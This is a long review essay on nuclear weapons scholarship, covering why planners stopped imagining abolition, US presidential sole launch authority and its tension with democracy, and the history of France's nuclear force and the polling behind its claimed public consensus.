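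The failure to plan for Scottish independence is better evidence. Independence could deprive Britain of its only nuclear base, so even a firm believer in deterrence had good reason to plan for it. A considered judgement that abolition is unsafe therefore cannot explain why nobody did. William Walker, a British scholar of nuclear politics, began studying the question after moving to Scotland in 1996. He told the researchers that no one had thought about it before.

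In 1995 the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had to decide whether to extend it. South Africa first wanted periodic extensions, each subject to a vote, which would have given the other members a regular chance to ask what the nuclear powers had done about disarmament. It then helped to secure an indefinite extension, while the United States pressured wavering delegates. Jean DuPreez, a South African diplomat, later said that his country "gave away" the only leverage that anti-nuclear states had. But that leverage was a threat to let the treaty lapse, and most non-nuclear states had their own reasons for wanting it to last, since it also bound their neighbours.

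Abolition remained part of public debate. After the Cold War, The Nation's *The Gift of Time* collected calls for it, many from people who had earlier shaped nuclear policy or planned nuclear war. Pelopidas, Taha and Vaughan document mostly a silence on abolition in official and expert planning, and they accept that this silence proves nothing by itself.

### Ideology or the best order available?

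Egeland argues that the same policies survive so many changes in circumstances because diplomats and experts share an "ideology of nuclear order". By ideology he means a kind of imaginary map that people use to find their way in politics, which need not be a delusion or even a conscious creed.

Egeland reconstructs this map from five articles that Shultz, Perry, Kissinger and Nunn published between 2007 and 2013. Many readers welcomed the articles as a revival of disarmament, but Egeland thinks they restated familiar beliefs. In his reading, the four men treat abolition as a distant vision that everyone shares and believe that deterrence keeps the world stable until it arrives. They see the present as exceptionally dangerous and think the urgent task is to keep the bomb out of dangerous hands. Their remedy is a series of practical steps, most of which have been proposed since the 1960s or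 earlier.

These beliefs are in tension, because if the world is on the brink of disaster after decades of the practical approach, that approach may be part of the problem. Yet each new danger becomes a reason to continue it, since any larger change looks too risky at such a moment. *The "Third Nuclear Age" and the politics of periodization* (2026), a conference paper, criticizes a newer idea on similar grounds, arguing that experts who announce a "third nuclear age" divide history in a way that leaves alternative policies out of the future.

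Egeland finds all or most of the five beliefs in documents as different as the UN Secretary-General's 2018 disarmament agenda and the Trump administration's nuclear policy of the same year. He takes this as a sign of how dominant the ideology is. It could also mean that he has defined the ideology too broadly, since a cautious person who had weighed every alternative might well hold all five beliefs.

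Walker defends the existing order, which he describes as a system of deterrence among the states that have nuclear weapons and a system of abstinence among the rest. The Non-Proliferation Treaty and American promises of protection make abstinence bearable, and the nuclear states owe a commitment to disarm in return. Walker knows that the order is unequal and that powerful states can damage it by cheating. According to Vaughan, he still considers it humanity's best hope of avoiding a nuclear catastrophe.

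Walker's order has held up better than many experts expected. Egeland himself recalls predictions that the treaty would fall apart, or that many more states would get the bomb, if the nuclear powers failed to disarm. The nuclear powers kept their weapons, yet nearly all states still belong to the treaty. This success does not answer a different objection, raised by critics such as the philosopher Bertrand Russell, that an order based on nuclear weapons would look stable until it failed.

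Walker once wrote that no other effective and legitimate nuclear order "is imaginable or capable of realization". The proposals of the 1940s and 1960s show that another order can be imagined. Whether one could be realised is a much harder question, which depends on what governments would accept and how well they could check on one another.

### Students with scissors and glue

Vaughan tested imagination more directly in spring 2024, with a first-year class on warfare and strategy at Aberystwyth University in Wales. The students already knew the basics of deterrence theory and its critics. In two-hour workshops, he gave them magazines and asked them to make collages on the theme "A future without nuclear weapons". He left out the word "disarmament" so that students could decide for themselves why the weapons were gone. The students made 33 collages, and Vaughan recorded 30 short interviews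 about them.

He found two patterns of thought. In the first, "nuclear exceptionalism", students treated the weapons as separate from the rest of society. They imagined a world without the bomb but with the same armies and rivalries, and pictured a return to world war. One student made a grey collage of twentieth-century battles and explained that without nuclear weapons there would be "a lot more destruction than with them". Another mocked up a newspaper front page about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan.

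Other students were more ambivalent, and Vaughan thinks this let them explore more possibilities. One cut up green fabric to suggest a fragmented peace. Another showed happy, colourful lives beside gravestones and words such as "slavery" and "murder". This student said "I don't have an answer for that" when asked how the absence of nuclear weapons would affect these other kinds of violence.

The study is small, and Vaughan, who supports disarmament, was interpreting work by students at his own university. He had no comparison group and doesn't report how many collages showed each pattern. Some newspapers on the tables had pictures of the wars in Ukraine and Gaza, which may explain some of the battle scenes. The theme also left out how the weapons had disappeared, which invited students to imagine the present world without them.

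The students who drew wars had no trouble imagining a world without nuclear weapons, but they disliked it. We can't tell from the collages whether they were repeating what they had learned in class or had thought about it and concluded that deterrence works.

In a 2024 article, Vaughan proposes a remedy he calls post-nuclear worldmaking. Scholars and campaigners would write detailed scenarios of disarmed worlds, then ask how each came about, what threatens it, and how it connects to the present. He agrees with Pelopidas that a disarmed future must be connected to the present, but he thinks campaigners have been too timid in offering only today's world without the bomb. Climate change and new technology may transform today's world anyway.

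One of his examples shows why the detail matters. The United States has such strong conventional forces that Russia and China might refuse any disarmament that left those forces intact. A scenario therefore has to cover what happens to American aircraft carriers and precision missiles, which a slogan about zero warheads can leave out. The World Order Models Project used a similar method from the 1960s to the 1990s to produce many blueprints for a peaceful world, though critics said it expected an academic elite to design a perfect order and talk everyone else into it.

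Worldmaking could also count against abolition. A fair set of scenarios would include some in which disarmament ends badly, and if most ended that way, that would be a reason to keep the weapons.

### Telling a closed imagination from a reasoned judgement

Some opponents of abolition have imagined a world without nuclear weapons in detail. In 1962 the strategist Thomas Schelling examined how deterrence would work under total disarmament, and Vaughan cites him as an early source of the fear that conflict in a disarmed world could escalate. The argument, which may be wrong, is that states would still know how to build the bomb, so in a crisis each would have a reason to rebuild it before its rival did.

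A reasoned judgement against abolition should leave a written record. The Acheson-Lilienthal consultants left one when they explained why inspection alone would fail. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025), an American think tank, describes their plan as the first intersection of disarmament thinking and real-world planning. Finding later studies that weighed the risks of abolition against the risks of keeping the weapons, by the same standards, would greatly weaken the case that planners had simply stopped imagining abolition. Finding that the archives held only studies of how many weapons to keep would strengthen it.

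A reasoned judgement should also change when its premises do. Egeland points out that neither research on the climatic effects of nuclear war nor evidence of near-accidents brought major political change. It would help to ask defenders of the weapons in advance what would persuade them to support abolition. They might name reliable inspection or a balance of conventional forces. If a government's conditions were met and it then added new ones, that would be strong evidence that it had decided to keep the weapons before it had reasons to.

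A third possibility, which neither label covers, is that officials can picture abolition, and may even favour it, but say nothing because they expect others to block it, as McNamara did when he asked for more warheads than he thought he needed. Others may keep quiet on purpose. Richard Butler, a former Australian ambassador for disarmament, argued that if the nuclear powers admitted they would never disarm, several countries would start weapons programmes. Researchers cannot tell such people from true believers using public documents, but they sometimes can using diaries, private letters and interviews with retired officials. The former planners who called for abolition in *The Nation* may have changed their minds when the Cold War ended, or they may only have become free to say what they already thought.

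## Who may launch: whether nuclear weapons can be controlled democratically

In the United States, only the president can order a nuclear attack. In *All the King's Weapons*, Knight-Boyle (2025) traces the written rule to a 1948 National Security Council paper. The Defense Department reaffirmed the rule in 2024.

The US president can order a nuclear launch without anyone's consent, and according to the Congressional Research Service, neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order. General Mark Milley, then the country's most senior military officer, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication" but not in the "chain of command". Officers are required to obey only legal orders, but doubts about an order's legality would more likely lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal.

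If an enemy launched missiles, satellites would detect the heat of their engines almost at once. Early-warning crews would judge how sure they were, and officers would bring increasingly senior people into a conference until it reached the president. Ground radars could confirm the attack about ten minutes after launch. A commander would go through the options with the president, which planners prepare in advance with lawyers' advice and a military aide carries in a briefcase. The president would choose one and give a personal code to prove their identity, and the Pentagon would send the order to the launch crews. A missile from Russia takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine near the coast takes about half that. Some analysts estimate that the other steps would leave the president less than ten minutes to decide.

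The president may also wait. Dumbacher notes in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that current policy allows the country to "ride out" a strike and retaliate later with the forces that survive. The United States has also never ruled out using nuclear weapons first, and the president has the same authority to order a first strike. The ten-minute deadline does not apply in that case, because no enemy missile is in the air.

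Presidential control began partly as a check on the armed forces. The secretary of war and the army chief of staff approved the July 1945 order to drop atomic bombs on Japan, which directed the air force to drop further bombs as soon as they were ready. Truman had little part in the order, and Knight-Boyle thinks this is probably a major reason why he took control of any further use in August. Kennedy kept this power, though in 1962 he told the Danish foreign minister that logic gave no reason for the president to have it. The American record of the conversation has him adding that "history had given him this power".

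In a 2023 poll, 61 per cent of Americans were uncomfortable with the arrangement. During the war with Iran, *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'* (Slovic and McDermott, 2026) appealed to legislators and officials to restrain the president, but under the existing procedure neither group can veto a launch.

### What the critics claim

The political theorist Langdon Winner thought that some technologies require a particular form of authority, and that the bomb is the most obvious case. In his view, it is so lethal that its owners need a centralised, rigid chain of command, whatever their form of government. He seems right about the need for such a chain, but we can infer little from it about who should be at the top, because launch crews could obey a committee of legislators as strictly as they obey a president.

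Robert Dahl, a political scientist at Yale, worried more about who gets to judge. In 1953 he called the control of atomic decisions an "indigestible element" in American democracy, according to Arms Control Wonk's *The Well-Read Wonk on Democracy & the Bomb* (2016). In a 1985 book he called the system that had replaced democracy in this area "guardianship". Foreign Policy In Focus' *Nuclear weapons are not only a threat to our survival but democracy* summarises this as a system in which only a small minority of citizens counts as qualified to decide. Dahl added that true guardians would need moral knowledge and the will to pursue the public good, as well as technical skill. The case for nuclear guardians is weakest on moral knowledge, since knowing how missiles work doesn't qualify anyone to judge how many deaths a threat is worth risking.

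The Harvard scholar Elaine Scarry calls the result a "thermonuclear monarchy". Harvard Magazine's *Nuclear weapons are incompatible with the U.S. constitution and democracy* (2014) describes her argument that the American Constitution put two checks on war. Congress had to declare it, and large numbers of citizens had to be willing to fight it. Nuclear weapons require neither, because they let a few people kill millions. Scarry also blames the bomb for the decline of Congress, which has not formally declared war since the bomb was invented. This claim is less convincing, because the United States fought for years in Korea and Vietnam with conventional weapons, and Congress had plenty of time to vote on a declaration. *Bomb Control*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, complains that she gives little credit to arms control and seems to make no use of Dahl.

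Daniel Deudney, a theorist of international relations, argues that nuclear weapons by themselves produce one-person rule, which he calls nuclear despotism, because only one person can decide in time whether to launch. In *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security*, he frames the wider problem as which political arrangements can preserve both security and liberty. Perkovich (2010), in *Book Review*, more hopefully suggests that conditions since the Cold War should allow deterrence to be combined with deliberation, so that the executive need not decide alone. If so, nuclear despotism depends on circumstances as well as on the weapons.

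### Three ways to control a government

Van Buuren tries to work out how much is due to each. In *The arsenal and the ballot box*, she defines democracy by procedure, which means that the people must be able to control policy, whatever they use that control for. She distinguishes three modes of control.

- In the representative mode, citizens elect leaders, know enough to judge them, and can remove them.
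- In the pluralist mode, organisations such as parties, unions and campaign groups press citizens' interests between elections, and courts and other institutions can contest decisions.
- In the participatory mode, citizens take part directly, for example through referendums and citizens' assemblies, or by refusing to cooperate.

Any one of these would be enough if it gave people real power over the decision. Van Buuren also assumes, for the sake of argument, that deterrence works and that its benefits outweigh the risks of having an arsenal, since a democracy that believed otherwise would do better to disarm. Her case therefore can't be dismissed as a disguised argument against deterrence.

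Leaving the launch decision to one leader, which she calls nuclear monarchy, excludes pluralist and participatory control at the moment of use, so the only democratic element left is that voters elected the leader.

### Why one person, and how to refuse

The usual justification for giving one leader sole authority to launch nuclear weapons depends on three claims. A state must be able to retaliate, it must be able to do so within minutes, and leaving the decision to officers would be worse than leaving it to one elected leader. If any of these claims is false, the state does not need to give one person that authority.

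Retaliation cannot stop missiles already in the air. It can only reduce later attacks by destroying weapons the attacker has not yet fired, and this helps only a country that still exists. According to a British estimate of 1954, ten hydrogen bombs of ten megatons each could effectively destroy the United Kingdom, and a similar calculation for France gave about fifteen. Firing back after such an attack would protect hardly anyone, though a large country might have more left to save.

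Governments prepare to retaliate mostly in order to deter, however, and some strategists think the mere possibility of retaliation is frightening enough to do that. On this view, known as existential deterrence, an arsenal deters just by existing, and nobody has to guarantee that the order to fire will get through. Thomas Schelling argued that uncertain threats can deter, and Kenneth Waltz argued that the prospect of nuclear attack makes leaders extremely cautious. But van Buuren points out that governments have an incentive to assume the worst instead, because a government that relied on existential deterrence and was wrong might lose the country.

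The need for speed is easier to question, because all the nuclear-armed democracies are thought to have weapons on submarines or mobile launchers that would survive a first strike and could retaliate days or weeks later. But a few warheads on the capital could kill everyone entitled to give the order. India has accepted this risk and plans for delayed retaliation, which would give it time to form a new leadership. Delay would also leave time to consult more people, though India has not obviously used it that way. Van Buuren observes elsewhere that, at the start of a nuclear war, no more people would decide for India's 1.4 billion citizens than for their neighbours in Pakistan. Waiting also exposes a country to invasion.

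If officers could fire after the leader's death, the leader would have no need to hurry. Several countries have arranged for this. British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister, to be opened after an attack, and France appears to have plans to pass the power to launch to an unelected official whose name is secret. In the United States, Eisenhower authorised certain commanders to launch if nobody could reach him. The last formal authority of this kind, held by the commander of North American air defence, seems to have ended in 1992. General Robert Kehler, who once commanded American nuclear forces, told Knight-Boyle that over time people recognised that the risks outweighed the benefits.

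Van Buuren finds a paradox in democratic control of a nuclear launch. Democrats want an elected leader to decide, but the leader must then do so before enemy bombs arrive, which leaves time for hardly anyone else to take part. But her objection to delegating the decision is mostly to secrecy, since voters can't hold an official to account if they don't know the official's name or orders. A parliament could debate the standing orders and publish them. This would also inform an enemy, but that risk may be acceptable if the orders are simple and the submarines are hard to find.

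The argument from speed does not apply to a first strike. In 1985 the United States estimated that it would have two or three days to decide whether to use nuclear weapons against a Soviet invasion of Europe. That is enough time to seek the consent of a small group of legislators or judges, although an open debate might provoke the enemy to strike first. Some proposals would require such consent, but the American president still has the same sole authority over a first strike as over retaliation.

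### The policy voters cannot choose

A public that is willing to fight a nuclear war can say so, and a public that rejects nuclear threats can vote to disarm. Many people may instead want a government that makes the threat but would never carry it out. They can't vote for that openly, because the enemy would learn from the vote that the threat was empty.

Candidates have the same difficulty. A candidate who intends only to bluff has to sound exactly like one who would fire. Voters may then elect someone who would fire, thinking that the candidate is bluffing, and van Buuren concludes that their vote cannot count as consent to nuclear use. If voters instead take the candidates literally, those who want deterrence without use have nobody to represent them. Even former leaders face criticism for admitting that they might not have fired.

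Voters have some influence over the temperament of the person who can order a launch. Arms Control Wonk notes that advertisements in the 1964 and 2016 American presidential campaigns urged people to choose the steadier candidate. Trusting someone's judgement in an emergency is an ordinary part of representation, and van Buuren may ask too much if she expects voters to approve each possible use in advance. But a steady candidate may still be willing to use nuclear weapons, and voters won't learn this from the campaign.

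Existential deterrence would make the choice available, because a government could promise never to use its weapons and rely on the enemy's doubts about that promise to deter an attack. Van Buuren concedes that this requires something close to doublethink. The public would have to believe the promise while the enemy did not fully believe it. A small doubt might be enough, since few leaders would risk their capital city on a foreign government's word. But the policy would be hard to defend in an election against a candidate offering a firmer threat.

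### Secrets that outlast the people who kept them

The American government takes an average of 57 years to declassify a nuclear document, according to the historian Matthew Connelly, whose work van Buuren cites. At that pace, a document from 1969 would be declassified in 2026. Nixon considered using nuclear weapons in 1969 after North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane. Scarry counts nine occasions on which presidents considered using nuclear weapons or came close, and says the public did not know about eight of them at the time.

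Governments have good reasons for some of this secrecy. They want to stop other states copying their designs, keep an attacker from finding their weapons, and avoid exposing a bluff. But no one can say how much secrecy these purposes require, so it tends to spread. American officials treated information about building nuclear weapons as "born secret", even when it came from public sources. They also denied accidents and greatly understated costs. India conceals even the costs of its nuclear power programme. *Why nuclear secrecy?* (2026), a conference presentation, argues that the special treatment of nuclear secrets comes more from the habits of the wartime American state than from the technology.

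Voters lose little if a warhead design or a submarine's position stays secret. A programme's cost and accident record are much more useful to voters than to attackers, and governments could publish both without giving up deterrence. Secrecy about whether a government is bluffing about using its weapons is harder to control. A democracy can normally debate which kinds of secret to allow and appoint somebody to check for abuse, but a government weakens its threat by admitting that it is hiding its real intentions.

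Briefing legislators in private doesn't solve the problem either. In *Trump's Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button*, Klippenstein (2026) published testimony by Elbridge Colby, a senior Pentagon official, that the department was increasing the president's nuclear options. Senators had received a briefing in a closed hearing that September, and Klippenstein writes that none had mentioned the disclosure in public.

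Openness alone would not produce an informed public. In a 2004 poll, most Americans guessed that their country had about 200 nuclear weapons. It had thousands, and independent estimates were easy to find.

### The limits van Buuren calls inherent

Van Buuren concludes that no strategy could make nuclear weapons fully compatible with democracy, because nuclear war happens fast, destroys the institutions that hold leaders to account, and affects people who have no vote.

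Citizens can resist a conventional war after it has begun. They can dodge the draft, strike or desert, and 250,000 Confederate soldiers deserted in the American Civil War. A nuclear war needs only a handful of people and could be over before anyone else had a chance to object. Resistance to conventional war has often taken effect late, however. The soldiers' strikes that Scarry praises came at the end of the First World War, after millions had died. Nuclear war also need not be instantaneous. The United States dropped its two bombs on Japan three days apart, and Truman then ordered a halt. A pause like that would give a leader time to reconsider, but it would rarely be long enough for the public to learn the facts and organise.

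After a war between nuclear powers, there might be no courts or elections, and perhaps no reliable record of who fired first. Van Buuren rightly limits this point to attacks on nuclear-armed states, because American institutions survived the bombing of Hiroshima, and voters who could have removed Truman in 1948 kept him in office.

A more serious difficulty comes from van Buuren's own premises. She says a democracy must ensure its citizens can keep governing, and she grants that deterrence helps to prevent attack. An arsenal might therefore make the loss of democracy less likely overall, even though it gives the country's own leader the power to cause that loss. Disarming would remove that power but would not stop a foreign leader from using nuclear weapons against the country. Her conclusion holds as a claim about control, since voters cannot remove a government after a nuclear war has destroyed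 it. But it doesn't establish whether disarming would improve a democracy's chance of lasting, because that depends on how likely war is with and without the weapons, which is unknown.

### People with no vote

Even if every American and every Russian voted on a nuclear war between their countries, only about 6 per cent of humanity would have a say. Van Buuren appeals to the "all affected" principle, that everyone affected by a decision should have a share in making it. Smoke from burning cities could ruin harvests on every continent, so under this principle everyone on earth should have a say.

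If democracy required the consent of everyone affected, hardly any national policy would count as democratic, so the objection is not specific to nuclear weapons. American interest rates affect borrowers in Kenya, and one country's carbon emissions affect all the others. The objection might be rescued by making a person's say depend on how much they stand to lose. Nuclear war would then be among the worst cases, because it could cost people their lives, but nuclear weapons would differ from other policies only in degree.

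Van Buuren also uses a narrower principle, that a state must give a say to everyone it coerces. A threat can coerce without being carried out, and Russia's nuclear threats have plainly been aimed at limiting what Ukrainians and their allies can do. It is less clear that nuclear threats coerce all of humanity, as she claims. The five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers have promised not to use nuclear weapons against the members of Latin America's nuclear-free zone. They could break that promise, and a war elsewhere could still starve people in a member state such as Uruguay, but people can be at risk from a war without being its target. Ordinary armies threaten foreigners too, so the principle would also condemn much conventional defence.

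Her strongest example is the citizens of countries under an ally's nuclear protection. They may host the weapons and become targets because of them, but they cannot vote out the president who would decide whether to use them. In the 1980s, American nuclear weapons in the Netherlands were secretly replaced despite the largest protests in the country's history. These citizens do have some power, because their governments can ask for the weapons to be removed. The United States withdrew its last warheads from Canada in 1984.

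Giving everyone a vote would require something like a world government. Deudney notes that even some people who want to transform the world order reject a world state, because they fear a despotism that nobody could check. If they are right, a world government could be less democratic than the arrangements it replaced.

### What a budget vote approves

Legislatures in nuclear democracies vote on funding for nuclear weapons every year. A defender of the present system could call that consent, but this depends on which decisions the vote covers. DCAF, a Geneva centre for the democratic control of armed forces, lists separate decisions: whether to acquire nuclear weapons, how to maintain and modernise them, what they are for, what doctrine governs them, and what limits to accept. A budget vote directly covers maintenance and modernisation. It can also influence the other decisions, because a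 president cannot order a strike with a missile that Congress refused to buy.

Van Buuren accepts that budgets affirm consent to having an arsenal but denies that they show consent to any use of it. Legislatures also fund the police without approving each arrest, but officers act under laws that the legislature wrote, and a judge can review what they did. By contrast, the American president may order a first strike under a rule that began in an executive paper, and a court probably wouldn't hear the case in time to stop it.

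Legislators can consent even to possessing nuclear weapons only if they know the price and can refuse to pay it. The understated costs weaken the first condition. On the second, War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* argues that Congress can still use funding and statutory mandates, but cannot itself enforce its requirements if the executive disobeys. It would then have to rely on appropriations, oversight or impeachment. Those remedies can change an arsenal over several years, but are too slow to use in the ten minutes before a launch.

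## France: a bomb without a vote and a consensus made by polls

In France, the first law to fund a nuclear force passed without a direct vote in the National Assembly. Michel Debré, Charles de Gaulle's prime minister, presented the military programme law in 1960 and met strong opposition. He used Article 49(3) of the constitution, under which a bill passes unless an absolute majority of deputies votes to bring down the government. Opponents tried three times and failed. France was fighting a war in Algeria, and a deputy who disliked the bomb could still have had good reasons to keep de Gaulle's government in office, so the failed votes don't show that most deputies wanted the bomb.

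### Bombers before a strategy

By 1960 officials had made the main choices about France's bomb. Work on it had gone on in secret under the Fourth Republic, the parliamentary regime that governed France from 1946 to 1958. *Unfit for purpose* (Pelopidas and Philippe, 2021) reconstructs the sequence from archives and interviews. In 1956 officials chose to build a bomb that aircraft could carry, because France had no experience with long-range missiles. In April 1957 the government ordered a prototype bomber, the Mirage IV, from the manufacturer Dassault. Prime Minister Félix Gaillard officially decided to test a bomb only a year later, on 11 April 1958. De Gaulle returned to power that June and made the programme a priority, and France exploded its first bomb in the Algerian Sahara in February 1960.

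France chose its weapons before deciding whom it wanted to deter and how, although its own account of deterrence implied the opposite order. General Philippe Maurin, who later headed the air force, said that France had no concept of nuclear defence when it ordered the prototype. In November 1961, when 50 bombers were already under contract, the chairman of the joint chiefs of staff told Debré that none of the service chiefs had made a worthwhile study of which weapons the force needed.

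In July 1959 Francis Perrin, one of the two heads of the French Atomic Energy Commission, warned de Gaulle that a small arsenal risked creating "a dangerous illusion of force and independence". Perrin thought the arsenal would bring little beyond prestige and would expose France to extreme danger in a war. But his note was top secret, so deputies debating the programme law a year later could not quote it. Alain Peyrefitte, one of de Gaulle's ministers, later concluded that France had decided to build the bomb "under administrative hypnosis".

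### A force that could not reach Moscow

The French air force flew its first nuclear deterrence mission in October 1964. The bombers were the first part of the nuclear force that the government declared operational, according to *L'armée de l'air effectue la première mission de dissuasion nucléaire* (2025), an account by IRSEM, the French military's research institute. Pelopidas and Philippe argue that the force was not a credible deterrent until 1974 at the earliest.

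The size of France's bomber force came from a plan for a joint attack. In April 1959 the French air force assumed that the United States, Britain and France would together destroy 20 Soviet cities. If France took two of them, about 40 bombers would be enough. France would have needed at least 316 to attack alone, which the air force did not consider credible.

The government then cancelled its planned long-range bomber because it cost too much and might have needed American engines. It bought a smaller version of the Mirage IV and 12 American tankers to refuel it in flight. Pelopidas and Philippe calculate that even with refuelling, the bomber could not reach Moscow. The route from the base at Cambrai was about 1,650 miles, and the bomber could refuel about 300 miles along it. That left 1,350 miles to fly with enough fuel for 860 at most.

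De Gaulle once said that France had to be able to kill as many Russians as there were French people, then about 48 million. Pelopidas and Philippe estimate that one of the early bombs would probably have killed between 40,000 and 130,000 people in a city. Even if all 40 bombs had reached large cities, they would have killed about five million. That might well have been enough to deter the Soviet Union, so falling short of de Gaulle's figure does not prove the force was useless.

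The French force's vulnerability was a more serious weakness. In 1972 British intelligence judged that a surprise Soviet attack would probably destroy all 18 of France's land-based missiles and that the bombers were very unlikely to survive. The only likely way for France to use these weapons was therefore to strike first, which British analysts found it "virtually impossible" to imagine.

General Pierre Gallois, the best-known French theorist of deterrence, relied on a form of existential deterrence, but even he required that the retaliatory force survive. De Gaulle also saw the force as a way to draw the United States into a nuclear war on France's side. "It is the starter," he told Peyrefitte in 1963. That prospect might have deterred Moscow, but only because of American weapons, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the bomb made France independent.

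There is less evidence about what Soviet leaders believed. Pelopidas and Philippe found little sign that Soviet leaders took the French force seriously. They report that in 1970 Leonid Brezhnev invited President Georges Pompidou to turn a launch key, then told Pompidou he had just destroyed France. A leader who jokes like this may still be cautious in a crisis.

France's position improved when its third missile submarine entered service in 1974, which let it keep one at sea at all times. Calame (2024), in *Nuclear Weapons*, a review of Pelopidas's work, dates the French force's credibility even later, to 1979. Nobody attacked France in the meantime, so it is hard to credit the French bomb with keeping the country safe in those years. But American forces were protecting Western Europe throughout, so this doesn't show that France would have been safe in a world without nuclear weapons.

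### How the opposition disappeared

Jean Monnet, a founder of European integration, told an American diplomat in 1961 that most "thinking people" in France did not favour the nuclear programme. This was his impression, and he moved among people who distrusted de Gaulle. But the main parties of the left openly opposed the bomb, and in 1972 the Socialists and Communists promised in a joint programme to give it up.

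The Communists accepted the nuclear force in 1977 and the Socialists in 1978, which left voters who wanted France to disarm without a major party to vote for. By then France had submarines on patrol, so the parties were deciding whether to scrap a working force, which is harder than deciding not to build one. François Mitterrand, a Socialist, kept the weapons when he became president in 1981.

The parties may have been following their voters. In the roundtable by Maguire and colleagues, Beatrice Heuser cites a recent doctoral thesis by Yannick Pincé, which found that the consensus among the parties was fragile at best and perhaps absent. The evidence on whether the public ever shared it comes largely from polls.

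### What the polls asked

In a standard French poll, 69 per cent of respondents said that France must have both nuclear and conventional forces for its defence. Another 8 per cent thought nuclear weapons alone would be enough. On these figures, more than three-quarters of the public supports having the bomb.

Pelopidas challenges this in *Repenser les choix nucléaires* ("Rethinking nuclear choices"), the 2022 book that the roundtable discusses. He and Fabrício Fialho designed two surveys covering nine European countries, each with between 700 and about 1,000 respondents per country. The polling company YouGov questioned 7,323 people aged 18 to 50 in June 2018, and IFOP questioned 6,938 adults in November 2019.

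The 2019 survey asked whether it is acceptable for a country's residents to be targets of a nuclear attack if this is part of their own or an ally's deterrence policy. In France and Britain, an average of about 19 per cent agreed, 49 per cent disagreed and 31 per cent had no opinion.

The question describes a real danger, since an enemy with enough missiles would try to destroy a country's nuclear weapons early in a war. But it leaves out the benefit that is supposed to justify the danger. A person can find it unacceptable to be a target and still believe that deterrence makes an attack less likely. Heuser's caution about the wording of his polls applies to this question, though she notes that official polls lead people the other way by calling the weapons a "deterrent", which implies that they will prevent a major war.

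Another question in the 2019 survey was fairer because it included the benefit. Across the nine countries, 65 per cent of respondents disagreed that the possibility of a nuclear accident is acceptable if having nuclear weapons protects their country from nuclear attack. But seven of those countries have no nuclear weapons of their own, so the figure is weaker evidence of French opinion.

The results can be consistent with the standard poll. In 2019, 85 per cent of French respondents said that it is never acceptable to use nuclear weapons. Many of them could still want France to threaten to use the weapons but never do so, the policy that van Buuren says no candidate can openly offer. On funding, only about 21 per cent of French respondents supported using their taxes to maintain the weapons if it meant less money for other policies, and 51 per cent did not.

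Many respondents knew very little about the subject. According to Heuser, almost 55 per cent in France and 44 per cent in Britain avoided questions because they felt they didn't know enough. More than 40 per cent of French respondents thought that Iran had nuclear weapons, while only 30 per cent knew that India had them and 25 per cent that Pakistan did. This lack of knowledge weakens both Pelopidas's results and the official ones, but especially the official claim of consensus. A government that cites a consensus is claiming that the public has accepted its policy, and people can hardly accept a policy whose risks they have never considered.

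The surveys don't show a majority for French disarmament either. Large majorities in all nine countries supported an international agreement to eliminate nuclear weapons, but such an agreement would disarm Russia too.

### Words and money

French officials commonly call the arsenal *la dissuasion*, meaning "deterrence". The name describes the weapons by the effect they are meant to have. Asking whether France should keep its deterrent then comes close to asking whether France should prevent attacks, and few people would say no. Matthew Evangelista, another reviewer in the roundtable, recalls hearing fears that India and Pakistan might launch their "nuclear deterrents" at each other, although a launch would mean that the weapons had failed to deter.

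Pelopidas blames French specialists for adopting the official vocabulary and dismissing people with other proposals as activists. He quotes the strategist Lucien Poirier, who suggested that showing doubt about deterrence "plays into the hands of the adversary". Poirier had a point, since deterrence depends on what an enemy believes. But if every public doubt makes the country less safe, citizens cannot question the policy without appearing disloyal, and the government never has to answer them.

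Newspapers can narrow the debate further by focusing mainly on the dangers of other countries' weapons. In *Le Monde*, *Le Figaro* and *Libération* between 2001 and 2019, references to the spread of nuclear weapons outnumbered all other nuclear topics combined, and most of those articles mentioned Iran. None of the three papers mentioned the possibility of a nuclear accident.

Research funding may help explain which questions experts ask. In *No such thing as a free donation?*, Egeland and Pelopidas (2022) examined 45 of the world's leading foreign policy think tanks for donations from companies that make or maintain nuclear weapon systems and from governments that rely on deterrence. They also interviewed people in the field. They found company money at 58 per cent of the think tanks, government money at 91 per cent, and both at 56 per cent. They write that effectively all of them took money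 from one or the other, although these percentages imply that 42 of the 45 did.

The government figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it covers 39 states, including every member of NATO, so a grant from the Norwegian foreign ministry counts the same as one from the Pentagon. The company donations are stronger evidence. In the 2018 financial year, the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington received at least $1.57 million from 11 companies in the nuclear weapons business.

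Egeland and Pelopidas found some direct censorship and more self-censorship, but they think selection matters most. Donors pay for the kinds of work they find useful, and the people who do that work stay in the field. Donors rarely tell analysts what to conclude, and an analyst can be sincere and still owe their job to this selection.

Such money plausibly changes research, but the survey cannot measure how much. Nearly every think tank took it, which left hardly any without it for comparison, and incomplete records often hid how much each donor gave. The evidence that money changes research therefore comes mostly from the interviews. In a shorter article, *Nuclear weapons stakeholders threaten independent analysis*, Egeland and Pelopidas call for greater transparency about funding as a first step.

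Other sources of money are shrinking. The Hewlett and MacArthur foundations have left the field because they saw little measurable progress towards their policy goals, according to the Wilson Center. If foundations leave because governments won't change their policies, researchers who want to study alternatives have to seek money from those same governments.

Independent research on nuclear weapons seems especially difficult in France. Pelopidas writes that French think tanks working on nuclear weapons depend almost entirely on the state bodies in charge of the arsenal and the companies that build it. His own programme refuses money from both, and from anti-nuclear activists. He searched seven French-language social science journals and found no article published since 1995 on the possibility of nuclear war. Official secrecy also makes research harder. The Nautilus Institute's *France*, a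 study of how the country controls its nuclear forces, notes that most public statements on the subject come from the executive.

### The fear of another 1940

Heuser's main objection is that Pelopidas leaves out the strongest reason for the French bomb. Germany defeated France in 1940, and rescue came only after four years of occupation. Many French leaders concluded that they could not depend on allies and needed a weapon that would make invasion unthinkable. This reasoning holds even if no other country has the bomb, because Russia could still threaten France with a large conventional army. Heuser says that no case for disarmament will be convincing until it deals with that danger.

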